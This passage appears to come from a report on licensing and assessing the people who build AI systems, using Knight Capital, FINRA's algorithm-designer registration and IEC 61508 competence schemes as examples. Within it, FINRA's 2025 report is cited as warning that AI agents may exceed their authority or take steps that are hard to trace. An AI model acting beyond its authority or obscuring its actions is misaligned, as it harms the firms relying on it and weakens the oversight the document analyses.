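- a code of conduct and detailed technical standards, which the profession writes and updates, with tribunals that can suspend or revoke a licence
- a malpractice standard, so that injured people can sue an engineer who fell short of accepted practice
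- protection for engineers who refuse an employer's instruction because it would break the profession's standards

US courts have generally rejected malpractice claims about software, partly because software engineers have no licensing system. Under Sharma's malpractice standard, a court would rely on expert witnesses to establish what competent engineers in the field normally do. Engineers who had followed accepted practice would usually avoid liability even if the result was bad, but those who had not could be liable to people they had never dealt with.

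Sharma compares engineers' right to refuse with that of doctors, whom a hospital can't order to see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently. If the engineering profession decided that publishing the weights of highly capable models was against the public interest, Meta could not make its engineers do it. Somebody would also have to give final approval to each product and take responsibility for everything from the choice of data to the safety testing, much as the engineer who seals the plans does for a building.

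This refusal would only be effective if the employer couldn't give the job to somebody without a licence, but the Texas exemption lets employers do this. Sharma's licence would cover company employees, which would avoid the main weakness of the software exam.

NSPE also wants people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems to meet the standards of professional engineers, but only when the systems directly affect public safety. That would cover software that controls a water plant. It probably wouldn't cover the payment agent, which can ruin a firm without injuring anyone. NSPE is an organisation of licensed engineers, so it has an interest in extending the licence to new fields, though it acknowledges that a licence doesn't guarantee safety.

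### The objections

ACM rejected licensing for software engineers in May 1999 because it thought licensing was premature and would do little for software quality. The Texas board had told an ACM panel that it wanted a licence to assure public safety, but the panel concluded that no test could do that. ACM's council members wrote in *Not Now, Not Like This*, published in Communications of the ACM, that "we do not have building codes for programs." They feared that a licence would reassure the public without making anything safer. ACM left a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society in June 2000 because ACM's council thought the committee had become too closely associated with promoting licensing.

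Knight and Leveson's task force then considered safety-critical software and unanimously opposed licensing its engineers as PEs. NCEES had moved to multiple-choice questions after legal challenges from candidates who lost marks on subjectively graded answers. Every question therefore needed one correct answer and several demonstrably wrong ones, and the task force doubted that anyone could test skill in safety-critical software that way. Updating an exam usually took three years. The pass mark also had to be low enough to let through most of the people industry needed, so a pass would show only minimal competence.

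These objections apply at least as strongly to AI agents, which change faster than software did in 2001. Sharma replies that medicine and law have always involved judgement, and that their standards began as crude rules against the worst practices and became more detailed over time. An early AI standard could require engineers to understand the statistics behind their models and to test for known problems. It could also allow for disagreement, as malpractice law does by accepting a minority view that responsible experts support. The exam committee's chair opposed licensing in print in 2005 but later changed sides, partly because of reading a history of how the United States came to license doctors.

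A minimum standard does seem possible, because many of the COVID tools had faults that an examiner could have asked about. Keeping a detailed standard current would be much harder. Thousands of experts spent six years producing the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which Sharma holds up as a model of careful standard-setting, and agents like the payment agent have been sold for less time than that.

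Licensing can also protect existing licence holders from competition. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma accepts that some licences have no good justification, but argues that they make most sense where customers can't judge quality. The suggested protections are a board half of whose members come from outside the profession, and enforcement by a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. Underfunding may be harder to prevent. State medical boards often lack the money and staff to monitor doctors properly, and an AI board would have to compete for investigators with some of the best-paying employers in the world.

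Licensing has costs for engineers too. Knight and Leveson warned that malpractice insurance cost up to $50,000 a year in some professions, and that courts and insurers might end up deciding what counts as good engineering. Sharma expects employers to pay the premiums, as hospitals do, but *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) still lists "extortionary insurance regimes" among the drawbacks of licensing.

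It is also hard to say who builds AI. The 2001 task force asked whether a software licence should cover people who write requirements, test code or manage projects, and whether using a spreadsheet counts as software engineering. Sharma raises similar questions about people who collect training data or who configure or test a model, and would let the licensing body decide and revise its decisions. Academic research and open-source work would not need a licence, because researchers don't offer a product to the public.

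For the payment agent, the decision to give it access to a bank account may matter more than how the underlying model was trained. Whoever makes that decision may work for the buyer and never have trained a model. The seal offers a partial solution, since a state could require a licence only from the person who approves the agent for use. That person would need enough time and access to check the rest of the team's work.

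The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) that he could see the appeal of Sharma's proposal, but that the idea "never seemed feasible". One reader asked in a comment how anybody could enforce a licence when people can download a model from anywhere in the world. Enforcement would be easier against companies that sell to banks and hospitals, because those customers could insist on a licensed engineer.

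### What a licence certifies when AI supplies the judgement

A newer objection is that a licence now certifies the wrong thing. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) argues that AI can produce competent-looking judgement, including diagnoses, contract reviews and compliance reports, at almost no cost. Licensing boards were set up to certify human judgement when it was scarce. A professional's finished work, like a portfolio, is now weaker evidence of competence. The law still requires a licensed engineer to sign off on a bridge, but it's no longer clear what the signature proves if a model did most of the analysis.

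Lovén suggests some replacements. A narrower credential could certify that a person can do one specific kind of work with AI, just as pilots need a separate rating for certain types of aircraft. Another could make its holder strictly liable for any AI output they sign, even if they weren't careless. Regulators could also certify the whole process that people and AI use to produce a piece of work.

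This is an opinion piece without measurements, and it is weaker evidence against licensing than it may appear. The failure at the Hyatt Regency was that nobody checked the change. The engineer was not the only person with relevant judgement, but the engineer's seal established who should have checked. A strict-liability credential would work in much the same way. It would give the signer a strong reason to check, but it wouldn't show that the signer was able to. Exams do lose some value if the argument is right, because AI is best at questions with a known correct answer. An examiner would learn more by giving candidates a plausible but faulty AI design and asking them to find the fault.

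### Certificates for managing AI agents

Companies already sell certificates to people who work with AI agents. Certiprof, for example, sells the *AI Agent Manager Professional Certification (AIAM™)*. Candidates have an hour to answer 40 multiple-choice questions online under remote supervision. In June 2026 the exam cost $200. It has no prerequisites and requires no course, work experience or programming. The certificate is valid for a year. Certiprof says it validates a person's ability to manage, supervise and govern AI agents "in real business environments".

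The product description lists the pass mark as both 80%, which would be 32 correct answers out of 40, and 28 correct answers, which is 70%. According to a notice on the page, AI generated the description and someone reviewed it for accuracy.

The difference affects how much a pass shows about a candidate's competence. Suppose a candidate knows the answers to 24 questions and guesses the other 16, each of which has four options. They would have about a 3% chance of getting at least 32 right, but about a 60% chance of getting at least 28. At the lower mark, they would have a 93% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, for which Certiprof would charge $600 in total.

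NVIDIA also charges $200 for its professional exam in agentic AI, a two-hour test of 60 to 70 questions aimed at people who build agents. The company likewise says the exam validates the ability to "architect, develop, deploy, and govern" such systems.

Passing either exam can show that a person knew much of the vocabulary and recommended practice that day, provided the remote supervision kept them from asking an AI model. That can help an employer screen out people who know nothing about agents. The software PE exam also tested knowledge, but its candidates usually had a degree and about four years of work under a licensed engineer as well, and those who went on to get the licence could lose it for bad work. Someone with the AIAM certificate may never have supervised an agent, and could keep supervising agents after losing the certificate.

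## Knight Capital and the registration of trading-algorithm designers

Managing an AI agent requires no certificate, but since January 2017 the people mainly responsible for designing trading algorithms at US brokerage firms have had to pass an exam and register with the industry's regulator. Less than five years earlier, a faulty algorithm at one such firm, Knight Capital, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The accident is a good test of what registration can do because the public record shows in detail what went wrong.

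### What happened on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Americas, based in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), its settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router, SMARS, split customers' orders ("parent" orders) into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. One of its old functions, Power Peg, relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, which broke Power Peg. Knight didn't retest the function, and the fault did no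 harm for seven years because nobody was using it.

The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new programme for retail investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new router code for the programme, intending it to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Setting the flag to "yes" would start the new function on servers with the new code, but would start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

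Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

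Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and, because it had no working counter, kept sending child orders after the parent orders were filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the parent orders as complete but did not pass this on to the router.

Knight had no procedures for an incident like this, so its technology team looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt at a fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

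In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 19,000 per order. The SEC (2013) press release gives 4 million as the number of orders, while the settlement reports 4 million completed trades and "millions" of orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also oversold 74 others by about $3.15 billion, including shares it did not own. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all the trades while the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at the wrong prices.

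Knight's trades piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing in the router enforced it. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a simple automatic check would have halted the router almost at once and prevented most of the trades. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

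### Nine people certified the controls

Knight was already subject to the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010 to prevent such losses. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond a preset financial limit. The chief executive must review these controls and certify every year that they comply with the rule.

Knight's compliance department began its assessment before the rule took effect in July 2011 and discussed it with business and technology staff. They mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Staff later disagreed about whether some of the firm's review procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only confirm they existed.

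Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly generated live quotes from disaster-recovery test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

In March 2012 the chief executive signed the certification, relying on a report that included signed certifications from eight senior employees. The chief executive's certification mistakenly stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. All nine believed that Knight complied, but their signatures were weak evidence of this because nobody had checked the part of the system that later failed.

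An outsider would have had little reason to worry, because Knight was one of the largest traders in the country and its chief executive had signed the required document five months earlier. Power Peg had not run since 2003, so years of normal trading gave no evidence about it.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million, about 2.6% of the loss, in its first case under the market access rule. Knight also had to pay an independent consultant to review its controls and how it developed and installed software. SEC staff could object to the choice of consultant and would receive the report. The SEC penalized the firm, and the settlement names none of the people involved.

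### Who has to register

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the self-regulatory organisation that oversees US brokers. Its *Regulatory Notice 16-21* explains a rule that requires people at member firms to register as Securities Traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy, or if they supervise or direct that work day to day. To register, they must pass the Series 57 exam. The rule covers trading in shares, options, preferred securities and convertible debt.

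Here, an algorithmic trading strategy is an automated system that generates or routes orders. The term excludes systems that only suggest trades and routers that pass on each order without splitting it. FINRA's examples correspond roughly to the following roles.

| Role | Must register? |
|---|---|
| Head trader who designs the strategy | Yes |
| Lead developer who directs the coding | Yes |
| Junior developer on the team | Usually not |
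| Staff who connect the algorithm to the firm's systems | Usually not |
| Designer employed by an outside vendor | No |
| Employee who directs a vendor's custom build | Yes |
| Employee who monitors a vendor's algorithm | Yes |

A significant modification is generally any code change that affects the strategy's logic and functioning. Switching market data suppliers generally doesn't count, but changing a benchmark the strategy uses, such as a share index, generally does.

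Algorithm designers take the Series 57, the same exam as human traders, and FINRA uses it to hold both groups to the same minimum standard of knowledge about securities rules. FINRA considered other exams, including a new one for algorithm designers, and decided the Series 57 was the most suitable. It wanted the people responsible for algorithms to have "a basic level of familiarity with the regulatory obligations of the firm". Registered designers also have to take continuing education.

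In its proposal (Federal Register, 2016), FINRA listed the misconduct it hoped better education would reduce. Algorithms had flooded markets with messages and made wash sales, in which the same party is effectively both buyer and seller. Some had failed to check orders for accuracy or to mark short sales (sales of shares the seller doesn't own). FINRA also worried that some designers might claim they did not have to know their firm's legal duties.

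Susquehanna, a trading company, doubted that registration would prevent such violations. It argued that strong system controls worked best, and that an exam could deter well-qualified developers and leave worse ones building the algorithms. It suggested training technology staff without registering them. FINRA replied that controls were critical but that an algorithm can run exactly as designed and still break the law, for instance because its designer never told it to mark short sales. This is a good argument for teaching designers the rules, but Knight had a different problem, since its software did something nobody had intended.

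FINRA asked firms how many people the rule would affect and what it would cost, but received no estimates. Its proposal therefore contained no baseline figures for checking later whether registration had reduced violations.

### Would the rule have prevented the accident?

The rule would have covered Knight's router. When the trading venue IEX asked FINRA about routers that split orders into child orders, FINRA confirmed that the rule covers them. Had it been in force in 2012, whoever led the development of Knight's new code would almost certainly have had to pass the exam.

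It is less clear whether the 2005 change was a significant modification. Moving the counter altered how Power Peg worked, which seems to fit the definition. But Knight no longer used Power Peg, so a firm could reasonably have decided that the change did not affect any strategy then in operation.

The technician who didn't copy the code to the eighth server would probably not have had to register. FINRA exempts staff who do the tasks needed to launch an algorithm, such as integrating it into the firm's infrastructure and testing the connections. FINRA doesn't mention copying code to servers, but that appears to be the same kind of work.

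Passing the exam would not have helped the technician, because knowing the rules on short sales doesn't help anyone notice a missing file. The SEC thought a second check of the installation could have averted the accident. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the broken counter, and monitoring the error emails could have revealed the problem before the market opened. A firm can adopt these ordinary engineering procedures whether or not its designers are registered.

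FINRA's notice repeats earlier guidance that firms should track new and changed code, review test results and have a suitable approval process, even for changes too small to count as significant modifications. Following that advice would have given Knight a better chance of catching the mistakes than having its lead developer pass the Series 57 exam.

A lead developer who had studied the market access rule for the exam might have asked which part of the router would block orders above the firm's limits. But Knight's compliance staff knew the rule, had discussed it with the technology staff, and still concluded that the controls were adequate, so a lack of knowledge of the rule probably wasn't the main problem.

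### What a named person adds

Registration would still have required Knight to decide who was primarily responsible for developing the router, and that person would have been an obvious one to ask whether all eight servers had the new code. Even if they didn't know, they would have had a reason to find out. The SEC's settlement mostly describes what "Knight" failed to do, and it doesn't make clear whether anyone at the firm considered the router their responsibility.

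Registered people must also have a registered supervisor, and if several people share that role, the firm must record who is responsible for what. FINRA lets a firm choose a supervisor for the lead developer from outside the usual reporting line, such as the trader who designed the strategy. That trader may know exactly what the algorithm is supposed to do but be unable to read its code, and may be in a hurry to see it running.

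Anyone can look up a registered person's employers and exams in BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database. It doesn't show which algorithms the person designed or how well they worked, so a client would still need a work record to judge the person's competence.

FINRA's stated goal is for each firm to have at least one registered person who understands both a trading algorithm's intended strategy and its technical implementation well enough to evaluate whether the algorithm will meet business goals and comply with the law. But the Series 57 exam tests only knowledge of the rules, and FINRA relies on the firm to pick a person who understands the code. A firm that is bad at judging its engineers will probably also be bad at picking this person.

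Naming someone does more to establish who is responsible than whether they are competent. Knight had nine named people, and none of them worked closely enough with the router to know what was on its servers. The lead developer is a better choice because they can inspect the code and order a retest. But FINRA's rule is narrower than the engineer's seal, which makes one person responsible for everything in a design. At a trading firm, the head trader can answer for the strategy and the lead developer for the code, while no registered person is responsible for installing it.

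The payment agent from the earlier sections falls outside the rule because it doesn't trade securities. Its buyer could still follow the same approach and ask the maker to name one person responsible for the design and another for releasing new versions. The buyer could then ask both about a recent change, including who checked it and how they would undo it. A maker that can't say who is responsible for releases may have the same gap as Knight.

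### AI agents from an outside vendor

FINRA has not written a separate registration rule for AI agents. In its annual oversight report, FINRA (2025) said that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. It warned that agents may exceed their authority, take steps that are hard to trace, or lack specialist knowledge. FINRA created no new requirements in the report, but suggested that firms consider where a person should check an agent's work and how to track its decisions.

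A month later, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, Ruppert, listed the kinds of agent that member firms were beginning to explore, including "trade execution agents", which analyse the market, generate strategies and carry out trades. This statement created no new requirements either, and InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) noted that formal rule changes had not yet appeared.

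In July 2026, FINRA asked firms in *Regulatory Notice 26-15* whether they use AI to handle, route or execute orders. It also asked whether it should issue AI-specific guidance on best execution, a broker's duty to seek the most favourable terms for its customers. The comment period closed on 25 September. The consultation is about the quality of trades and doesn't propose changing who must register, so the 2017 rule appears to apply to an AI agent as it would to any other algorithm.

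Suppose a brokerage gets an AI agent from a vendor, and the agent chooses trades and places the orders itself. The agent's designers don't have to register because they work for the vendor. If the brokerage commissioned the agent, the employee who directed the vendor must be registered. If it bought a finished product, the only person the rule clearly covers is the employee who monitors the agent's performance. The brokerage remains responsible for what the agent does, and FINRA's 2025 report encouraged firms that outsource work to check that they still comply with the registration rule.

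The monitor's exam is useful because someone who knows the trading rules can recognise a wash sale or an unmarked short sale in the agent's records. But the monitor may never have seen the agent's code, and the vendor may refuse to show it. Regulators have also had difficulty getting access to secret trading code. The people who understand how the agent works are employed by the vendor, where FINRA's rule doesn't require anyone to pass an exam. A firm that buys an agent this way will often be unable to meet FINRA's goal of having a registered person who understands both the strategy and its implementation.

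FINRA's definition of a significant modification is also hard to apply to an AI agent. An employee could completely change the agent's trading strategy by rewriting a few sentences of its instructions, without editing any conventional code. Since changing a benchmark counts as significant, changing the instructions probably should too. A new data feed, which FINRA generally treats as insignificant, could matter much more for an agent that reads the news and decides what to buy.

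The requirement for a registered designer doesn't apply when the vendor updates the underlying model, because a third party made the change. The monitor then has to notice any difference in how the agent trades. FINRA's 2025 report suggests recording which model version a firm used and when, and it lists keeping an inventory of vendors' software and its versions as an effective practice. A brokerage that does both can at least connect a change in trading to an update, if the vendor announces its updates.

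FINRA limited its registration rule for algorithm designers to systems that trade without material human intervention, although the Principal Traders Group of the trade association FIA had argued that partly automated systems can cause the same problems. So if a brokerage has an employee approve every trade, the people who built or adapted the agent may not need to register, though the employee probably would, as a trader. Requiring approval is safer only if the employee has time to examine each trade, which is unlikely when there are hundreds a day. FINRA said in 2016 that it would consider a broader rule once it had some experience with the narrower one.

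Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, said at a conference that firms should have people who are accountable for AI processes and look at the results, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He expected this to become more important as AI agents become more autonomous.

### When the customer brings the agent

The responsible person is hardest to identify when the customer rather than the broker chooses the AI agent. Several US brokers began offering agentic trading in 2026, including Public in March and Robinhood in May, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Robinhood treats the agents that customers connect to their accounts as third-party tools and says it does not control, supervise or audit them.

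In this arrangement, the agent's designers work for an AI company, and a private investor decided to use it. FINRA's rule applies only to people associated with its member firms, so it doesn't appear to require the designers or the investor to register. It's also unclear whether the broker must have a registered person monitor an algorithm it doesn't regard as its own.

In a June 2026 letter to the SEC, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats asked when an AI agent or its developer would have to register under securities law. They also asked whether a customer's decision to use an outside agent relieves the broker of any duties, and what analysis the SEC had done of AI models' ability to comply with the law. They requested answers by 31 July. In *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026) reported finding no public reply by 13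 August.

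## How industry assesses safety engineers under IEC 61508

FINRA tests what algorithm designers know about trading rules and relies on their firms to judge whether they understand the code. In chemical plants, railways and other fields where a design error can kill, employers judge competence more systematically. They define a job, list what a competent person must be able to do in it, and assess each engineer against the list.

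### The standard and its failure targets

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system responding correctly when something goes wrong. The International Electrotechnical Commission published the first edition in 1998, and the second, IEC (2010), is still current. Some industries have their own versions, such as IEC 61511 for process plants.

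Suppose a chemical reactor can burst if its pressure gets too high. A sensor measures the pressure, a small industrial computer compares it with a limit, and a valve cuts off the feed if the pressure exceeds that limit. This shutdown system may not have to act for years, so the key measure is its chance of failing when it is needed. IEC 61508 sorts such systems into four safety integrity levels, or SILs.

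| Level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

If the pressure rises dangerously once every ten years, and the owner will tolerate at most one burst every 5,000 years, the shutdown system can fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed. That puts it in SIL 2. The standard offers methods for choosing a level but doesn't set one for any particular system.

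By the 3/*n* rule, confirming this target from operating experience would take about 1,500 successful shutdowns, or 15,000 years of operation. Engineers can calculate the chance of a random hardware failure from the failure rates of the parts. They can't calculate the chance of what the standard calls a systematic failure, such as one caused by a wrongly specified pressure limit or a software mistake. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), IEC's draft of the third edition, acknowledges that such failures generally can't be quantified. A company may still claim that its system meets the target if it has followed all the standard's requirements, which are based on industry's experience and judgement.

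A SIL therefore depends heavily on the people who did the work. Generowicz (2013), in *Competency Based Assessment in Functional Safety*, reports that at least 90% of 35 major industrial incidents between 1987 and 2012 came from multiple systematic failures. He attributes most of these failures to human error in specification, design, installation and operation, and thinks the underlying problems are usually managerial.

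The first edition of IEC 61508 recommended that everyone involved, including managers, have training, knowledge, experience and qualifications relevant to their specific duties. The second edition made competence a requirement. Generowicz points out that the standard doesn't specify how to define or assess competence. The employer has to decide what an engineer must be able to do, what counts as evidence and who judges it.

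### The British guidance

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), worked with professional bodies for engineering and computing to write *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007), which gives employers a method for assessing safety engineers. Companies don't have to follow it, but those that do will normally be doing enough to comply with British law, and inspectors may use it as an example of good practice. It has 15 principles in four phases.

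| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Plan | 1. Define purpose and scope according to risk |
| Design | 2. Establish competence criteria; 3. Decide processes and methods |
| Operate | 4. Select and recruit staff; 5. Assess competence; 6. Develop competence; 7. Assign responsibilities; 8. Monitor competence; 9. Deal with failure to perform competently; 10. Manage assessors' and managers' competence; 11. Manage supplier competence; 12. Manage information; 13. Manage change |
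| Audit and review | 14. Audit; 15. Review |

The scope is much wider than that of FINRA's registration rule and includes installers, maintenance staff, and managers who affect safety mainly through decisions about money. At Knight Capital, it would have covered the technician who missed the eighth server. Under the first principle, an employer should also consider ways to depend less on competence. An automatic comparison of the code on Knight's eight servers would probably have helped more than any assessment of the technician.

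### One engineer's assessment

HSE illustrates its method with an engineer it calls John Smith, who designs software for SIL 2 and SIL 3 shutdown systems in the chemical and petrochemical industries. His role description also covers the size of the systems, the type of controller, the programming languages and the kind of employer, an experienced company familiar with the process-industry standard.

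Each role consists of several activities, and each activity has its own criteria. One of Smith's activities is turning requirements into a design. As evidence, he presented a design specification for a controller that runs a sequence of operations in a car plant. He could identify the important constraints in this kind of program, such as checking the safety conditions in every state. He also showed how the design followed company procedures and how someone could test it. The assessor concluded that he was an experienced software designer with "no specific expertise in shutdown system design."

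The controllers and programming languages are similar, but a production sequence runs all day, so many of its faults show up quickly, while a shutdown program can hide a fault for years until the plant needs it. HSE says that someone competent to write engine-management software for cars may not know how a computer-controlled suspension fails, and isn't fully competent to write its software until they do.

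The example ends with the assessor's conclusion, but the principles indicate what the employer should do next. If the shortfall is minor, Smith could do a very similar job under closer supervision by someone who checks the results and takes overall responsibility. It's debatable whether never having designed a shutdown system is a minor shortfall, particularly at SIL 3. The employer could start him on less critical parts and place him with an experienced shutdown team for a few months.

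The assessor signs a record of the criteria Smith met, the context in which he met them, any restrictions, a plan for his development and the date the assessment expires. Smith gets a copy. His employer may give him only work that the record covers, and must let him refuse anything else. The employer should reassess him before the expiry date, and consider whether the assessment still holds whenever his duties or working context change.

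Suppose that a year later a routine test finds that one of Smith's programs ignores a pressure sensor. The employer has to find out why before deciding what to do about him. HSE's list of possible causes includes pressure to cut corners, poor leadership, illness, and a failure of the competence scheme itself, such as too little supervision. If Smith wasn't to blame, the employer must make that clear in his record. If he was, the employer updates the record, changes his duties or supervision, and assesses him again. HSE also warns employers to be careful about connecting the scheme with performance reviews, because staff may see it as a way to punish them. Engineers who fear punishment will be slower to report mistakes.

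The method has some of the strengths of a structured interview, because an assessor asks about real work and compares the answers with criteria set in advance. But HSE gives no figures on how well these assessments predict performance. The employer also writes the criteria and usually appoints the assessor, who may be a colleague under pressure to find enough people for a project. HSE wants assessors to be as impartial as possible and to be assessed themselves, which helps, but companies are still mostly checking their own staff. Aviation regulators go further and let some company engineers certify designs on their behalf.

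HSE asks companies to consider letting staff keep evidence of their own competence and take it with them when they leave. This would help when an engineer's work records belong to a former employer, since an assessment record can describe what the engineer showed an assessor without including the design itself.

### Certificates in functional safety

Engineers can also buy proof of their knowledge from an outside body. Generowicz compared the main certificates as they stood in 2013.

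| Certificate | Preparation | Test | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified Functional Safety Expert (CFSE) | Course or self-study | Exam with a pass mark of 80% | Required, but less for people with an engineering degree |
| TÜV Rheinland FS Engineer | Three-day class | Exam on the fourth day | Degree and three years in functional safety |
| TÜV Rheinland FS Expert | Candidate develops a complete course and exam | TÜV Rheinland reviews the material and the candidate's career | Engineering qualification and ten years in functional safety |

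The programme behind the CFSE described it as "the proof of competence demanded by safety standards". Generowicz, who holds the FS Expert certificate himself, asks which qualification best measures competence and answers "none of them". In his view, an exam can test whether someone understands the standards and can calculate a system's probability of failure, but it isn't practical to examine whether they can write robust software, get complete requirements from a client, judge how a change will affect safety or lead a team. The International Society of Automation, which sells short courses with multiple-choice exams, says its own certificates recognise education only.

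The issuers also ask for years of experience, but the research on hiring found that years of experience barely predict performance. The exam is easier to defend, because the same research found that tests of job knowledge did almost as well as structured interviews. An outside body also sets the pass mark, so an employer short of staff can't lower it. Competence-based assessment has problems too. Generowicz notes that its early users struggled to write criteria clear enough that the result didn't depend on the assessor's personal judgement.

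HSE says a certificate can reduce the effort of an employer's assessment but shouldn't replace it. It advises employers to ask how far the test considered real experience, how well its context matches the job, and whether candidates took it straight after training, when it may measure only short-term memory. That last concern applied to FS Engineer, the most popular certificate on the market, whose exam came the day after a three-day class.

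### The third edition and AI

Voting on the third edition of the standard's general requirements closed on 13 November 2026. IEC's entry for the edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), still listed it as in development and gave no result of the vote. The 61508 Association, a UK industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Until then, the 2010 edition applies.

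According to IEC, the new edition has "more detailed requirements on competence of people", but the public summary doesn't spell them out, so it's unclear how much freedom employers will keep. The list of changes in the 2025 draft didn't mention competence. Both the draft and the new edition have a new annex on independence. In the draft, this annex sets minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate, audit and assess a system.

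The 2025 draft deals with AI by sorting software into three technology classes, which come from a 2024 ISO and IEC technical report. Roughly, engineers can develop class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs extra methods, but suitable ones exist. For class III, nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods. The draft applies to class I software, and to class II software together with a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It doesn't cover class III software, although companies can still use SILs for the hardware that runs it. A payment agent built on a large language model would probably be in class III, since nobody can specify in advance how it will respond to every message.

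ISO/IEC TS 22440 was still in preparation in 2026. The comment period on its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April. The first part contains the requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, it covers three situations: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects against a system using AI, and AI as a tool for designing or checking safety functions.

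The second situation is the most useful for the payment agent. A short conventional program could block any payment to an account the firm hasn't approved, or stop all payments once the day's total reaches a limit. Existing methods are good at assessing the people who write such programs. But the protection works only where a simple rule can identify the danger, and a daily limit can't detect that the agent has paid a genuine supplier twice for the same delivery.

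It's also unclear how much testing an AI system needs. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), by an engineer at a consultancy, describes this as still quite an open question for algorithms that can give different outputs for the same input.

### Engineers who rely on AI

The third situation, AI as a design tool, affects how to assess the engineers themselves. Siddique, whose five dimensions of competence include operational experience and judgement, argues that AI assistance can make a safety engineer's work worse without anyone noticing. When an engineer asks an AI model for a list of hazards and then reviews it, gaps in the list can narrow what the engineer thinks to look for, an effect Siddique calls a "competence shadow".

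He proposes four causes. Engineers start to think in the AI's categories. They spend most of their time checking the listed hazards instead of looking for missing ones. When they find a hazard the AI left out, they doubt themselves and may drop it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes shorten the schedule.

He then turns this into a formula. Let *a* be the chance that the AI finds a given hazard, *h* the chance that the engineer would find it working alone, and *s* the fraction of the engineer's ability that survives all four effects. The share of hazards they find together is

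*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *h*

With factors of 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 for the four effects, *s* is about 0.10. If the AI finds 65% of hazards and the engineer would find 85% alone, the two together find only 68%.

The formula follows from the assumptions, but Siddique measured none of the numbers. He describes them as illustrative and calls for controlled studies to find the real values. He also assumes that the four effects multiply, which is plausible but untested. The closest evidence he cites is a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities. The experiment shows that the effect can be large, but it dates from 2023 and did not involve safety engineering.

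The calculations also have problems. For these values, Siddique says that reviewing an AI's list is no worse than working alone once the AI finds 74% of hazards, but his formula gives 84%. He estimates that engineers who write their own list first and then ask the AI for gaps will find 90% of hazards. This estimate leaves out time pressure, although he says time pressure affects the engineer's first list. If time pressure from managers cuts the engineer's effectiveness by 15%, the figure he suggests elsewhere for a less rushed process, the result falls to 81%. If people and the AI instead work separately and then combine their lists, they find 88% with three human analysts. With one analyst, they find 84%, slightly less than the engineer alone.

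Reviewing the AI's list is still the worst option in all these variations, so the advice to let the engineer go first seems reasonable. Better models would shrink the difference. If the AI finds 90% of hazards, an engineer reviewing its list would end up with 91%, more than an engineer working alone would find.

Better models make it harder for assessors to judge the engineer. In that last case, the engineer contributes less than one percentage point, so a thorough hazard analysis reflects the quality of the AI and reveals almost nothing about the person who signed it. Siddique suggests that assessors ask who or what produced each part of an analysis, and in what order. They could also describe an unfamiliar system, ask the candidate to list its hazards without AI, and then provide an AI-generated list with a few deliberate omissions and errors. The first list would show what the candidate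 can find alone, and the second step would show whether they keep a correct finding when the AI disagrees.

### Assessing an AI designer the same way

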